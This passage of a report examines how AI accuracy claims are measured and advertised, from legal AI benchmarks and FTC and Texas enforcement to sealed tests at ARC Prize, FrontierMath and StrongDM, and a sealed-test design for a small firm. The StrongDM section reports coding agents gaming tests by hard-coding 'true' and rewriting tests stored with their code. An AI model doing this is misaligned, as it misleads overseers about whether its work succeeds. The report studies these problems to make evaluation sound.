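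LexisNexis also said that it had released a new version in late April 2024, after the researchers finished testing Lexis+ AI. When a product changes, outside tests and the vendor's own figures can both soon go out of date, which is a reason to publish the version and date with any score. On its website, LexisNexis publicised the favourable half of the results in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, which promoted the tool's lead over Ask Practical Law AI.

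### Newer tests by Vals AI

Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, has since run larger comparisons with the vendors' cooperation. Its first legal report, in February 2025, covered tasks such as summarising documents and answering questions about them. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) lists the four vendors evaluated, including Thomson Reuters. LexisNexis withdrew, telling Artificial Lawyer (*Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025) that a major upgrade had made the analysis out of date.

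A second report, Vals AI's *VLAIR* of October 2025, covered legal research. Law firms contributed 200 questions typical of everyday practice, with model answers. The vendors never saw the questions. Three specialised tools and ChatGPT answered them in July 2025, as did practising lawyers who could use any resource except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing where it came from.

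| Measure | Three legal AI tools | ChatGPT | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the answers given | 78–81% | 80% | Lower than every AI product |
| Overall score, including sources and presentation | 74–78% across all four AI products | 74–78% across all four AI products | 69% |

The products were about 80% accurate on ordinary questions, which is far below what the early advertisements implied but better than the lawyers' result. The comparison may slightly favor the software. The lawyers wrote shorter answers, which could lose marks for omitting part of the model answer, but they received fewer scores of zero. A client might prefer a brief, correct answer to a longer one that is occasionally entirely wrong. On the other hand, Vals AI asked the products each question only once, whereas a lawyer using them could add context or ask again.

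The specialised tools scored six points higher on average than ChatGPT for citing relevant and valid law. All but one of the participants did worse on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, with scores 14 points lower on average. As in the Stanford test, the result depends on the mix of questions.

Vals AI's legal research report has no figures for the products that Magesh and colleagues tested. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part but then did not want its results published.

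A right to withdraw can raise the published scores. Suppose ten equally good products each have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors on 200 questions, and the five lowest scorers withdraw. The other five would average about two points too high by luck alone. The effect is larger if the products differ in quality, because the weaker ones tend to withdraw. The Vals scores are reasonable evidence about the four products that stayed, as they were in July 2025, but poor evidence about the market. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is a customer.

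### A detector trained on the wrong kind of text

Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold an AI Content Detector meant to show whether a person or a language model had written a text. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, Workado advertised an accuracy of over 98% on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law against deceptive advertising, brought a case against the company in April 2025. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found an accuracy of only 53% on general-purpose content.

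Workado claimed that it had trained the detector on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and other everyday writing. Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025) reports the FTC's allegation that the training data consisted only of academic abstracts and text generated by ChatGPT. CyberScoop reports that Workado did not build the model but took it from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* (2025) quotes the complaint's allegation that Workado never tested the detector's accuracy on marketing copy and other plain text, which its users typically submitted.

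A detector of this kind learns whatever separates the two groups of text in its training data. Abstracts are short and formal, and most move from the problem to the method to the findings. Small departures from the way a machine writes an abstract may reveal a human author. Blog posts and product descriptions follow different patterns, so those clues may be missing or misleading. Fomin's classifiers for malicious prompts failed in a similar way, because they learned to recognise which dataset a prompt came from rather than whether it was malicious.

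The complaint's phrase "the same accuracy rate" suggests that the 98% came from a test on text like the training data. If so, the figure may have been correct for abstracts, and the 45-point drop to 53% is mostly due to testing on a different kind of text. A test on held-out abstracts would not have revealed the drop. Many small deployers are in Workado's position and can easily repeat a score that someone else measured on different inputs.

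The 53% also needs a definition. The FTC's announcement calls it the accuracy rate on general-purpose content, but the complaint, as quoted by Truth in Advertising, gives 53.2% as the share of AI-generated text that the detector identified. These can be very different measures. If *s* is the share of AI texts that a detector catches and *h* is the share of human texts that it correctly clears, its accuracy on an even mix is

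(*s* + *h*)/2.

If *s* is 53.2%, a detector that never mislabeled human text would be right 77% of the time, and one that mislabeled half of it would be right 52% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. A writer whose client runs every article through such a tool most needs to know *h*, which neither 98% nor 53.2% gives. On either reading, the result is far below what Workado advertised.

Workado settled, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* (2025) dates the final order to 28 August 2025. The company cannot advertise the detector's accuracy without evidence, and it must notify its customers.

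### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' records and drafts clinical notes. According to Healthcare Dive, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which is the same limit. At least four Texas hospitals used the software.

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement. His office alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and that publishing them might have broken the state's consumer protection law, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. This allegation is weaker than a measured error rate, such as the one the FTC cited against Workado.

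Pieces denies any wrongdoing. It told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. The agreement, an assurance of voluntary compliance, lasts five years, and the company stressed that it involved no financial settlement. According to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, Pieces must either clearly disclose what such metrics mean in any advertising that uses them or have an outside auditor substantiate them.

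A rate this low is extremely hard to establish. Under the 3/*n* rule, a company would need about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries without a single severe error to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000. If a clinician needed five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, the review would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. If reviewers missed one severe error in five, the company would need about 375,000 summaries. It could use software to screen the summaries first, but it would have to show how many severe errors the software misses.

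The definition can change the figure just as much. If the rate counts statements instead of summaries, and a typical summary contains 50 statements, one severe error per 100,000 statements means one in every 2,000 summaries. The word "severe" also excludes an unknown number of lesser errors. If one error in a hundred qualifies as severe, the rate for all errors is one in 1,000 statements. A hospital can't compare two products, or decide how carefully its doctors should read the notes, until it knows the unit and the threshold for "severe", so the duty to disclose definitions may be more useful to hospitals than a revised number.

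### Three faults in a published figure

An advertised accuracy figure can mislead because no adequate test supports it, because the test used the wrong inputs, or because the definition of error favours the seller. Each problem needs a different fix, and a company can correct one without correcting the others.

A product that hasn't been adequately tested may well be as good as its maker says, but neither the maker nor the customer has grounds to believe it. Texas in effect raised this doubt about Pieces. The remedy is to collect enough cases to support a claim that precise.

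Adding test cases doesn't help if they differ from what customers submit. If Workado had tested its detector on 100,000 abstracts, it would have had a very precise estimate of its accuracy on abstracts, which its customers didn't need. It needed to test samples of the marketing copy and web pages they submitted. Critics can also choose the wrong inputs, which was Thomson Reuters' objection to the Stanford questions.

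A favourable definition is harder to notice, because the company can test the right inputs, grade the answers honestly and still publish a misleading number. Suppose the support assistant from earlier handles 1,000 ordinary conversations. It answers 900 correctly and completely, and fails to help in 50 without stating anything false. Another 35 answers are wrong but link to a real help page, and 15 cite a page that doesn't exist.

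| What the company counts as an error | Errors | Advertised result |
|---|---|---|
| A citation of a page that doesn't exist | 15 | "98.5% free of hallucinations" |
| Any false statement | 50 | "95% free of errors" |
| Any failure to answer correctly and completely | 100 | "90% accurate" |

All three results are true, but a customer who reads "98.5% free of hallucinations" will probably expect about 15 bad conversations and will get 100. The company could avoid the misunderstanding by publishing all three counts, since each requires the same grading work.

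### What the law asks of a published figure

The general US rules on advertising apply to AI accuracy figures, as there is no special rule for them. Under an FTC policy from the 1980s, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. Running a test after a complaint arrives is not enough. How much evidence a company needs depends on factors such as the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field would consider adequate. If an advertisement implies a particular kind of support, such as the measurement implied by an exact figure like 98%, the company needs at least that support.

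The FTC applied this approach to a single company, Workado. The order permits accuracy claims only with "competent and reliable evidence" that the product is as accurate as claimed, so the evidence has to match the scope of the claim. A good test on abstracts could support an advertisement for a detector of AI-written abstracts, but not an advertisement that mentions blog posts.

An advertisement that relies on a favourable definition can be deceptive under US law even if it is literally true, because the FTC considers how a reasonable customer would understand it. Magesh and colleagues warn that legal AI vendors who use "hallucination" without saying which mistakes they mean may face false advertising claims, including from competitors. The warning applies equally to a company that advertises "100% on our internal tests" after tuning its product to those tests, because a customer could reasonably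 take the figure as a measure of how well the product works.

The European Union goes further for some products. Article 15 of its 2024 AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include some used in hiring, education, credit scoring and policing, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Providers must declare that level, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. The Act also covers the choice of test inputs by requiring test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose.

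These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

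Even then, outsiders will check few of the declared figures before a product goes on sale. Under the 2024 Act, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance. The main exception is biometric systems, such as face recognition, which need an outside assessor unless the provider follows recognised technical standards. Systems built into products such as medical devices go through the assessment that already applies to the product. Authorities can demand a provider's documentation later, so a company that declares 98% accuracy should expect to have to justify that figure.

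The duty to declare accuracy will also leave out many products. An ordinary assistant for billing questions is not on the high-risk list. A legal research tool is on the list if the provider intends it to help judges research and interpret the law, but not if the provider sells it only to law firms.

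## Tests kept sealed from the developer: ARC Prize, FrontierMath and StrongDM

Developers can't tune a product to test cases they have never seen, so some organisations hide cases from whoever does the tuning. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, tests companies' models on unpublished puzzles. Epoch AI, a research institute, runs a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath, which OpenAI paid for. StrongDM, a security software company, hides test cases from the AI agents that write its code.

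### ARC Prize's three sets

ARC Prize's newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed.

ARC Prize's testing policy divides its tasks into three sets. Anyone may use the public tasks. The semi-private set is for testing commercial models, which run on their developers' servers, so ARC Prize has to send the tasks there. It requires the developers to agree not to keep them, but admits that some may leak over time. Only a few trusted parties have access to the private set, which the foundation uses to decide its competition for self-contained programs. According to ARC Prize (2025), entrants in the 2025 contest saw semi-private scores while it ran, and the organisers used the private set once, at the end.

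A "verified" score comes from a single run that ARC Prize itself conducts on the semi-private set. Three outside academics review the testing methods, but they don't check each result. ARC Prize also tells developers in its policy not to treat the test as a development tool or expect repeated feedback. This rule serves the same purpose as the Ladder and similar algorithms, but relies on an understanding between people. Small deployers can rarely get a verified score for a commercial product, because ARC Prize normally requires commercial interfaces to earn over $10 million a month.

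ARC Prize also watches for overfitting by comparing scores on the public and semi-private sets. It expects higher scores on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 because the public ones are harder. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol instead scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official leaderboard. Familiarity with the public games could explain the gap, but so could a few unusual games, since the public set has only 25.

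### Why one model scored both 100% and 70.3%

ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3 on 17 November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's other figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, 70.3%. Both can be correct because ARC Prize used two harnesses, its term for the software a model needs around it to play a game.

The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features built by the model's developer. For OpenAI's models, it preserves hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

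In July 2026, OpenAI had complained about the original set-up, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that tests should use the changed settings because its own products do. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard approach keeps comparisons fair. In September, ARC Prize began to report both kinds of result, with labels.

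The 70.3% therefore measures how well the model plays under the same minimal conditions as its competitors, and the 100% how well it plays with its developer's own memory tools. The higher figure is more useful to a company that builds on those tools, but the lower one is probably a better guide if the company's software discards the model's reasoning between requests.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
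|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 79% | 97.7% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapters. Fable's 79% on the standard harness comes from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). ARC Prize's list doesn't label the 97.7%, but it must come from the adapter if the standard score is 79%.

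Scores also vary with reasoning effort. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard scores range from 17.5% to 62.7% across six effort settings, and the adapted scores from 96.7% to 99.9%. The headline 99.9% is the best of six single runs, and the run at maximum effort scored 98.6%. The runs cost between $17,000 and $50,000 each, well above the $10,000 limit in the foundation's current policy.

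### FrontierMath and its funder

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. The benchmark consists of original problems written by mathematicians, and most would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch AI explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned the 300 core problems, owns them, and has access to the problems and solutions except for a holdout. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about this arrangement.

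Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It got permission shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. It then named OpenAI in an updated paper but didn't explain who owned the problems or who could see the solutions. In January 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the funding. Epoch AI responded that it had a verbal agreement with OpenAI not to train models on the material, and that it should have insisted on being open with contributors.

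Even without training on the problems, OpenAI could have used them as a development set, choosing between versions of a model by their scores. Epoch AI did not accuse OpenAI of doing this, but had no way to rule it out. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who believed OpenAI's reporting was accurate but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it without testing the model on the holdout set. Glazer confirmed in a statement collected in *bruce's Shortform* that the holdout set did not exist yet.

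Epoch AI then prepared 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. Withholding the solutions prevents a developer from training on the official answers, but the developer could still train on similar problems or pay mathematicians to solve the originals.

For Tier 4, a later set of 50 harder problems, Epoch AI hid some of the problem statements too. *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 unpublished problems, with their solutions, and that Epoch AI kept the other 20 to itself. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems across two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen. That is 25% of the hidden problems and 11% of the others, the reverse of what leaked answers would produce. With only eight solutions, however, the difference could be due to chance. If the solutions had fallen at random among the 48 problems, at least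 five would have been in the hidden group 18% of the time.

### o3 at "over 25%" and at 10%

*Nobody's perfect OpenAI o3 o4 reasoning models have some kinks* reports that when OpenAI presented o3 in December 2024, its research chief, Mark Chen, said the model could get "over 25%" on FrontierMath in "aggressive test-time compute settings". Epoch AI tested the released model and got 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* dates that result to 18 April 2025. The difference between the two scores is about four standard errors, which is too large to be luck, but there are several innocent explanations.

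The released o3 differed from the December version. In Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI says the company optimised the released version for cost and general usefulness. OpenAI's test probably also used more computing power, which can raise scores considerably. On an older ARC Prize benchmark, the December version scored 76% with limited computing and 88% when the testers lifted the limit, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness and an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch's own test used 290.

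None of these explanations requires misconduct, and Chen had mentioned the computing settings. But anyone who took the 25% as a forecast for the product would have expected more than twice the score Epoch AI measured. The comparison can't show whether OpenAI's access to the problems helped, because Epoch AI tested a different model, mostly on problems OpenAI also had.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

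Few people can read a hidden test, so its mistakes can last for years. Mathematicians who reviewed a random sample of FrontierMath problems a second time for Epoch AI found errors in about one in 20. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In the version released on 12 June, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, a total of 42%.

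Some of the mistakes had unfairly lowered models' scores. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that a faulty grader had rejected correct answers to one Tier 4 problem from GPT-5 Pro and four settings of GPT-5.2, lowering each one's score by about two percentage points. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the June corrections while the rankings stayed broadly similar, much as ImageNet rankings did when researchers replaced the pictures in that test.

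According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, FrontierMath now has 338 problems, 12 of them public, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the rest. Tier 4 has little room left to measure progress. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 unpublished problems.

Epoch AI has since built a benchmark that needs no secret answers. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026, so there was no answer key to leak. The problems are public and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. People or AI systems have since solved 17 of them, and future models may learn those solutions in training, although Epoch AI notes that no model it had tested by late October had a knowledge cutoff late enough to include them. This approach doesn't work for most of a support assistant's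 answers, because no program can prove that a reply to a customer is right.

### StrongDM's hidden scenarios

At StrongDM, coding agents do the tuning, so the company hides test cases from them instead of from its staff. In July 2025 its technology chief, Justin McCarthy, and two colleagues set up a team in which people neither write nor review code. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that the agents soon found ways around the tests. An agent could pass a narrow test with code that only returned "true", and it could rewrite a test stored alongside the code.

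The team therefore turned to scenarios, which it often stores outside the code. Each scenario describes something a user does from start to finish. An LLM judges the runs through all the scenarios, and the score, which McCarthy calls satisfaction, is the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user. The team also built copies of outside services such as Okta, Jira and Slack, so it can run thousands of scenarios an hour without touching the real services. If a copy behaves differently from the real service, a scenario can pass even though the product would fail.

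Hidden cases can catch code that only satisfies the visible tests, as they did in the earlier code-writing experiments. McCarthy compares the scenarios to a holdout, but the agents also use the results to revise their code. They can adapt to those results without reading the cases, just as the vote of coin flips was tuned using only scores. The size of this effect depends on the number of scenarios and the amount of feedback, and McCarthy gives neither figure. The agents could also learn to write output that the judge scores highly, as Wahi's optimiser did with its fixed preamble.

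There is little evidence of how well StrongDM's method works. The company says it uses the method for production code, but McCarthy gives no satisfaction scores, defect rates or comparison with human-reviewed code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* points out that StrongDM makes security software, where undetected faults can be especially serious. Willison asks how anyone can prove that software works when agents write both the code and the tests, and calls this "the most consequential question in software development right now".

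### Secrecy and independence

| Question | ARC Prize, semi-private set | FrontierMath | StrongDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the cases? | ARC Prize | Mathematicians working for Epoch AI, with OpenAI's money | StrongDM |
| Who can see them? | ARC Prize; developers' servers receive them during a run | Epoch AI; OpenAI sees most of them | StrongDM's staff, but usually not the coding agents |
| Who runs the system? | ARC Prize | Epoch AI or OpenAI, each for its own tests | StrongDM |
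| Who grades? | ARC Prize, using code | Whoever runs the test, using code and the answer key | An LLM judge that StrongDM sets up |
| Who decides on publication? | ARC Prize | Epoch AI or OpenAI, each for its own results | StrongDM |

Secrecy and independence are separate. StrongDM keeps its scenarios secret from the agents but controls every step of the test. Epoch AI was independent of OpenAI when it tested o3, but OpenAI had access to most of the problems. ARC Prize's testing has a considerable degree of both secrecy and independence.

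Keeping a test secret mainly limits the adaptivity gap, while independent testing protects against other problems, such as lenient grading or selective publication of results. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* opens with a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, but The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that ARC Prize published a score of 62.7% the same day.

Customers have no such second source for a company's internal tests. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of that announcement and found that the hallucination rate on an internal OpenAI test had gone from 4.2% to 2% and later back to 4.2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the performance available to users. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the model's technical documentation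 didn't give the number of test items, so outsiders could hardly judge which figure was better.

Control over publication matters even when an outsider runs and grades the test. Vals AI kept its legal questions hidden from the vendors but let them withdraw their results. ARC Prize doesn't let sponsors delay or suppress a score, and it publishes results for an unreleased model within 30 days of the model's release. A tester paid by a developer can still be independent if it controls publication. When xAI paid Epoch AI to evaluate Grok 4, the agreement let Epoch AI publish any result, and Epoch AI reported a score of 2% on Tier 4.

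### What each run exposes

Testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the company that made it. ARC Prize relies on agreements not to retain data, which outsiders can't verify. It also releases a new version of its benchmark roughly every year in case the old tasks have leaked, and turns off web search because a model could reveal a task by searching for it.

Epoch AI protected the problems differently for DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, by running it on the servers of another company, Fireworks. Because of frequent errors there, Epoch AI used a random sample of 100 of the 290 problems, which made the margin of error about 1.7 times as large.

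Sealing a test also makes it harder for outsiders to check. ARC Prize publishes its testing code and recordings of games, and Epoch AI publishes 12 problems, but readers have to trust that the hidden cases are sound. Public samples are an imperfect guide to those cases, as ARC Prize's harder public games show. Epoch AI also cannot let another institute inspect the commissioned problems without OpenAI's written permission.

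A small deployer has less to fear if the model's developer receives its sealed test cases during a run. The people who must not see the cases are those tuning the prompt, and they work at the deployer.

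## A sealed test for a company of ten people

A small deployer can keep a test hidden from its own engineers with a few dozen hours of work. Suppose the company with the support assistant has ten employees, two of whom tune the prompt, and the assistant handles 3,000 conversations a month. The design below is an illustration, and its hours, pay rates and scores are assumptions.

### 400 conversations from one month

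1. An employee who doesn't work on the prompt, here called the custodian, uses a script to draw 400 conversations at random from the past month.
2. The custodian replaces names, account numbers and other personal data with invented ones.
3. A customer-service employee writes down what a correct reply must contain in each case.
4. The custodian assigns 100 cases at random to the development set and seals the other 300 in storage that neither the engineers nor their coding agents can open.
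5. When a release is ready, the custodian runs it on the sealed cases, and the customer-service employee grades the replies.
6. A second employee grades 60 of the same replies without seeing the first grades.

The draw should cover a full month because questions about bills cluster when the bills go out. A random draw also makes an operational profile unnecessary, because each kind of conversation turns up about as often as it does in real traffic, including kinds nobody thought to list.

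The custodian can't replay a whole conversation, because a customer's second message depends on the assistant's first reply. The script therefore cuts each conversation at a randomly chosen customer message and saves the account records from that moment. The new version then writes the next reply. The score is the share of replies that are right, which is usually higher than the share of conversations that go well from start to finish. If a conversation takes three replies and each has an independent 92% chance of being right, all three are right about 78% of the time.

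Husain and Shankar warn on hamel.dev of "criteria drift", where people change their minds about what makes a good answer as they read more examples. The customer-service employee should therefore practise on the 100 development cases, revise the criteria while doing so, and finalise them before grading any sealed reply.

Suppose that the first grader passes 55 of the 60 shared replies, the second passes 54, and they agree on 57. That is 95% agreement, but two people who each pass about nine replies in ten would agree 83% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

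(0.95 − 0.83)/(1 − 0.83) ≈ 0.70.

Both graders failed four of the replies, and they disagreed on another three. They should settle those three and check whether the same misunderstanding affected other grades.

If 276 of the 300 replies pass, the score is 92%. Its standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08/300), or 1.6 points, so the 95% margin is about ±3 points. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for scores near 100%, gives an interval from 88.4% to 94.6%.

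| Work | Minutes per case | Cases | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing personal data | 3 | 400 | 20 |
| Writing criteria | 3 | 400 | 20 |
| Grading the development cases once | 5 | 100 | 8.3 |
| Grading the sealed cases once | 5 | 300 | 25 |
| Second grading | 5 | 60 | 5 |
| Total for the first release | | | 78.3 |

Each later release takes another 30 hours of grading. With four releases, the first year comes to about 168 hours, or roughly four weeks of one person's time.

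Official guidance suggests the opposite split. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States. It recommends, as a starting point, using 70 to 80% of the cases for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final evaluation. With 400 cases, that would leave 80 to 120 for the final score, with a margin of five to six points.

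However, the guidance is for outside evaluators who work with existing benchmarks, and the Network adds that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more than its percentage. The company receives 3,000 new conversations a month and can add development cases whenever it likes, so it can seal most of this sample. It should still keep the two sets completely separate, as the guidance recommends. The Network calls tuning on the cases used for the final result "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in this kind of work.

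### Opening the test

The company should fix the pass mark before it opens the test. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), explains that this prevents anyone from changing the mark after seeing the results. Suppose the company requires 270 passes out of 300. The table shows how often versions of different quality would reach that mark.

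| True accuracy of the version | Chance of at least 270 passes |
|---|---|
| 85% | under 1% |
| 88% | 16% |
| 90% | 55% |
| 92% | 91% |
| 95% | over 99.9% |

IMDA also allows a company to adjust the mark after testing if it can justify the change, for instance because another safeguard now catches some of the errors. A company that publishes its score would do better to apply any new mark only when it next opens the sealed test.

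The company should open the test once per release, for a single candidate. If the engineers submitted five versions that were each 88% accurate and made independent errors, there would be a 59% chance that at least one reached 270. Versions of the same prompt share most of their errors, so the real chance would be lower, but still above the 16% for a single version. The custodian therefore logs every opening with the date, the version, the underlying model, the reason and the total. Anyone who reads the log can see whether a score of 276 came from the first attempt or the fifth.

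The engineers receive only the total. An attacker who saw 12 totals could gain about six points on a set of 300 yes/no cases, compared with 17 points on a set of 40, according to the formula for the vote of coin flips. Engineers trying to improve a product would gain much less from the totals.

But they will want to read the 24 failures. Once they have seen a case, it can't stay in the sealed set, so they replace it with a recent conversation. The old case becomes a development case and joins the regression suite when the assistant passes it. But if they replace only the failures, the score rises even though the assistant hasn't improved. The same version would pass about 22 of 24 new random conversations, and if it still passed the 276 old ones, its score would rise to 298 out of 300, or 99%.

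To avoid this, the custodian can release 50 cases chosen at random from the whole test, then replace all 50. At 92% accuracy, about four of them would be failures for the engineers to study. If the engineers need to read all 24 failures, the company has to replace all 300 cases.

The company should also rerun the test when the supplier changes the model, even if the prompt hasn't changed. The Network advises evaluators to record the model version and provider with each result, because two providers can serve the same model with significantly different capabilities. Each rerun counts as an opening and goes in the log.

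The custodian can use the saved grades to compare the old and new models case by case. If the new model fails 20 cases that the old one passed, and passes 10 that the old one failed, the score falls by 3.3 points, with a margin of error of ±3.6. This is a reason to look more closely at live conversations, but it isn't firm evidence of a decline.

### Correcting for an LLM judge

An LLM judge could save most of the 25 hours. Commey estimates that grading 1,000 cases costs roughly $10 to $50 with an LLM judge and at least $1,000 with human graders. At five minutes a case, $1,000 is only $12 an hour, so a skilled grader would cost considerably more.

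A judge's pass rate is not the assistant's accuracy, but the company can convert one into the other if it knows how often the judge errs. In Zhou's notation, where *a* is the true accuracy and the judge rejects a share *m* of right answers and accepts a share *f* of wrong ones, the judge's pass rate is

*r* = *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f* = *f* + *a*(1 − *m* − *f*).

Solving for *a* gives

*a* = (*r* − *f*)/(1 − *m* − *f*).

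Suppose the judge passes 99% of good answers and half of bad ones, and reports 95% accuracy. The true accuracy is then (0.95 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.01 − 0.50) = 0.45/0.49, or about 91.8%.

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. To estimate the two error rates, the company runs the judge on answers that people have already graded. If the judge rejects 1 of 100 answers that people marked right, *m* is about 1%. If it accepts 25 of 50 that people marked wrong, *f* is about 50%.

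At 92% accuracy, someone would have to read about 625 random replies to find 50 wrong answers. Failures from older versions are easier to collect, but a judge may detect them more readily than the current version's mistakes. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a pilot sample of about ten right and ten wrong answers, then using the results to decide how many more of each kind to label.

When the assistant is accurate, this sample often needs more right answers than wrong ones, because a small error in *m* affects almost every case. If the judge rejected 3% of good answers instead of 1%, the same reported 95% would correspond to an accuracy of 95.7%.

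*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the method in a study of scientific peer review. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of points made by different reviewers were similar, and the researchers checked its judgements against 164 hand-labelled pairs. It correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then corrected its results on 65,704 pairs, with intervals that also allowed for the uncertainty in the two error rates.

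That uncertainty can be large. By the formula Lee and colleagues use, the standard error of the corrected accuracy is approximately

√[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *a*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*w* + *a*²*m*(1 − *m*)/*g*] / (1 − *m* − *f*),

where *n* is the number of cases the judge grades, and *w* and *g* are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the hand-graded sample. The table applies it to an assistant with 92% accuracy and a judge that rejects 1% of good answers.

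| Who grades | Hand-graded answers | Judge-graded answers | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 300 | 0 | ±3.1 points |
| People | 150 | 0 | ±4.3 points |
| Judge that passes 50% of bad answers | 150 | 300 | ±6.6 points |
| Judge that passes 50% of bad answers | 150 | 3,000 | ±4.6 points |
| Judge that passes 10% of bad answers | 150 | 300 | ±4.1 points |
| Judge that passes 10% of bad answers | 150 | 3,000 | ±2.4 points |

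The company would do better to have people grade 150 random replies than to use the lenient judge. The stricter judge is worth using if it grades a full month of conversations.

The correction also assumes that the two error rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that they can change greatly when the answers come from a different model. The paper measures a judge by 1 − *m* − *f*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that ignores the answer. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when it judged Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 when it judged Gemma 3's. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the more accurate one appear worse, with a confidence interval that made the wrong result look conclusive.

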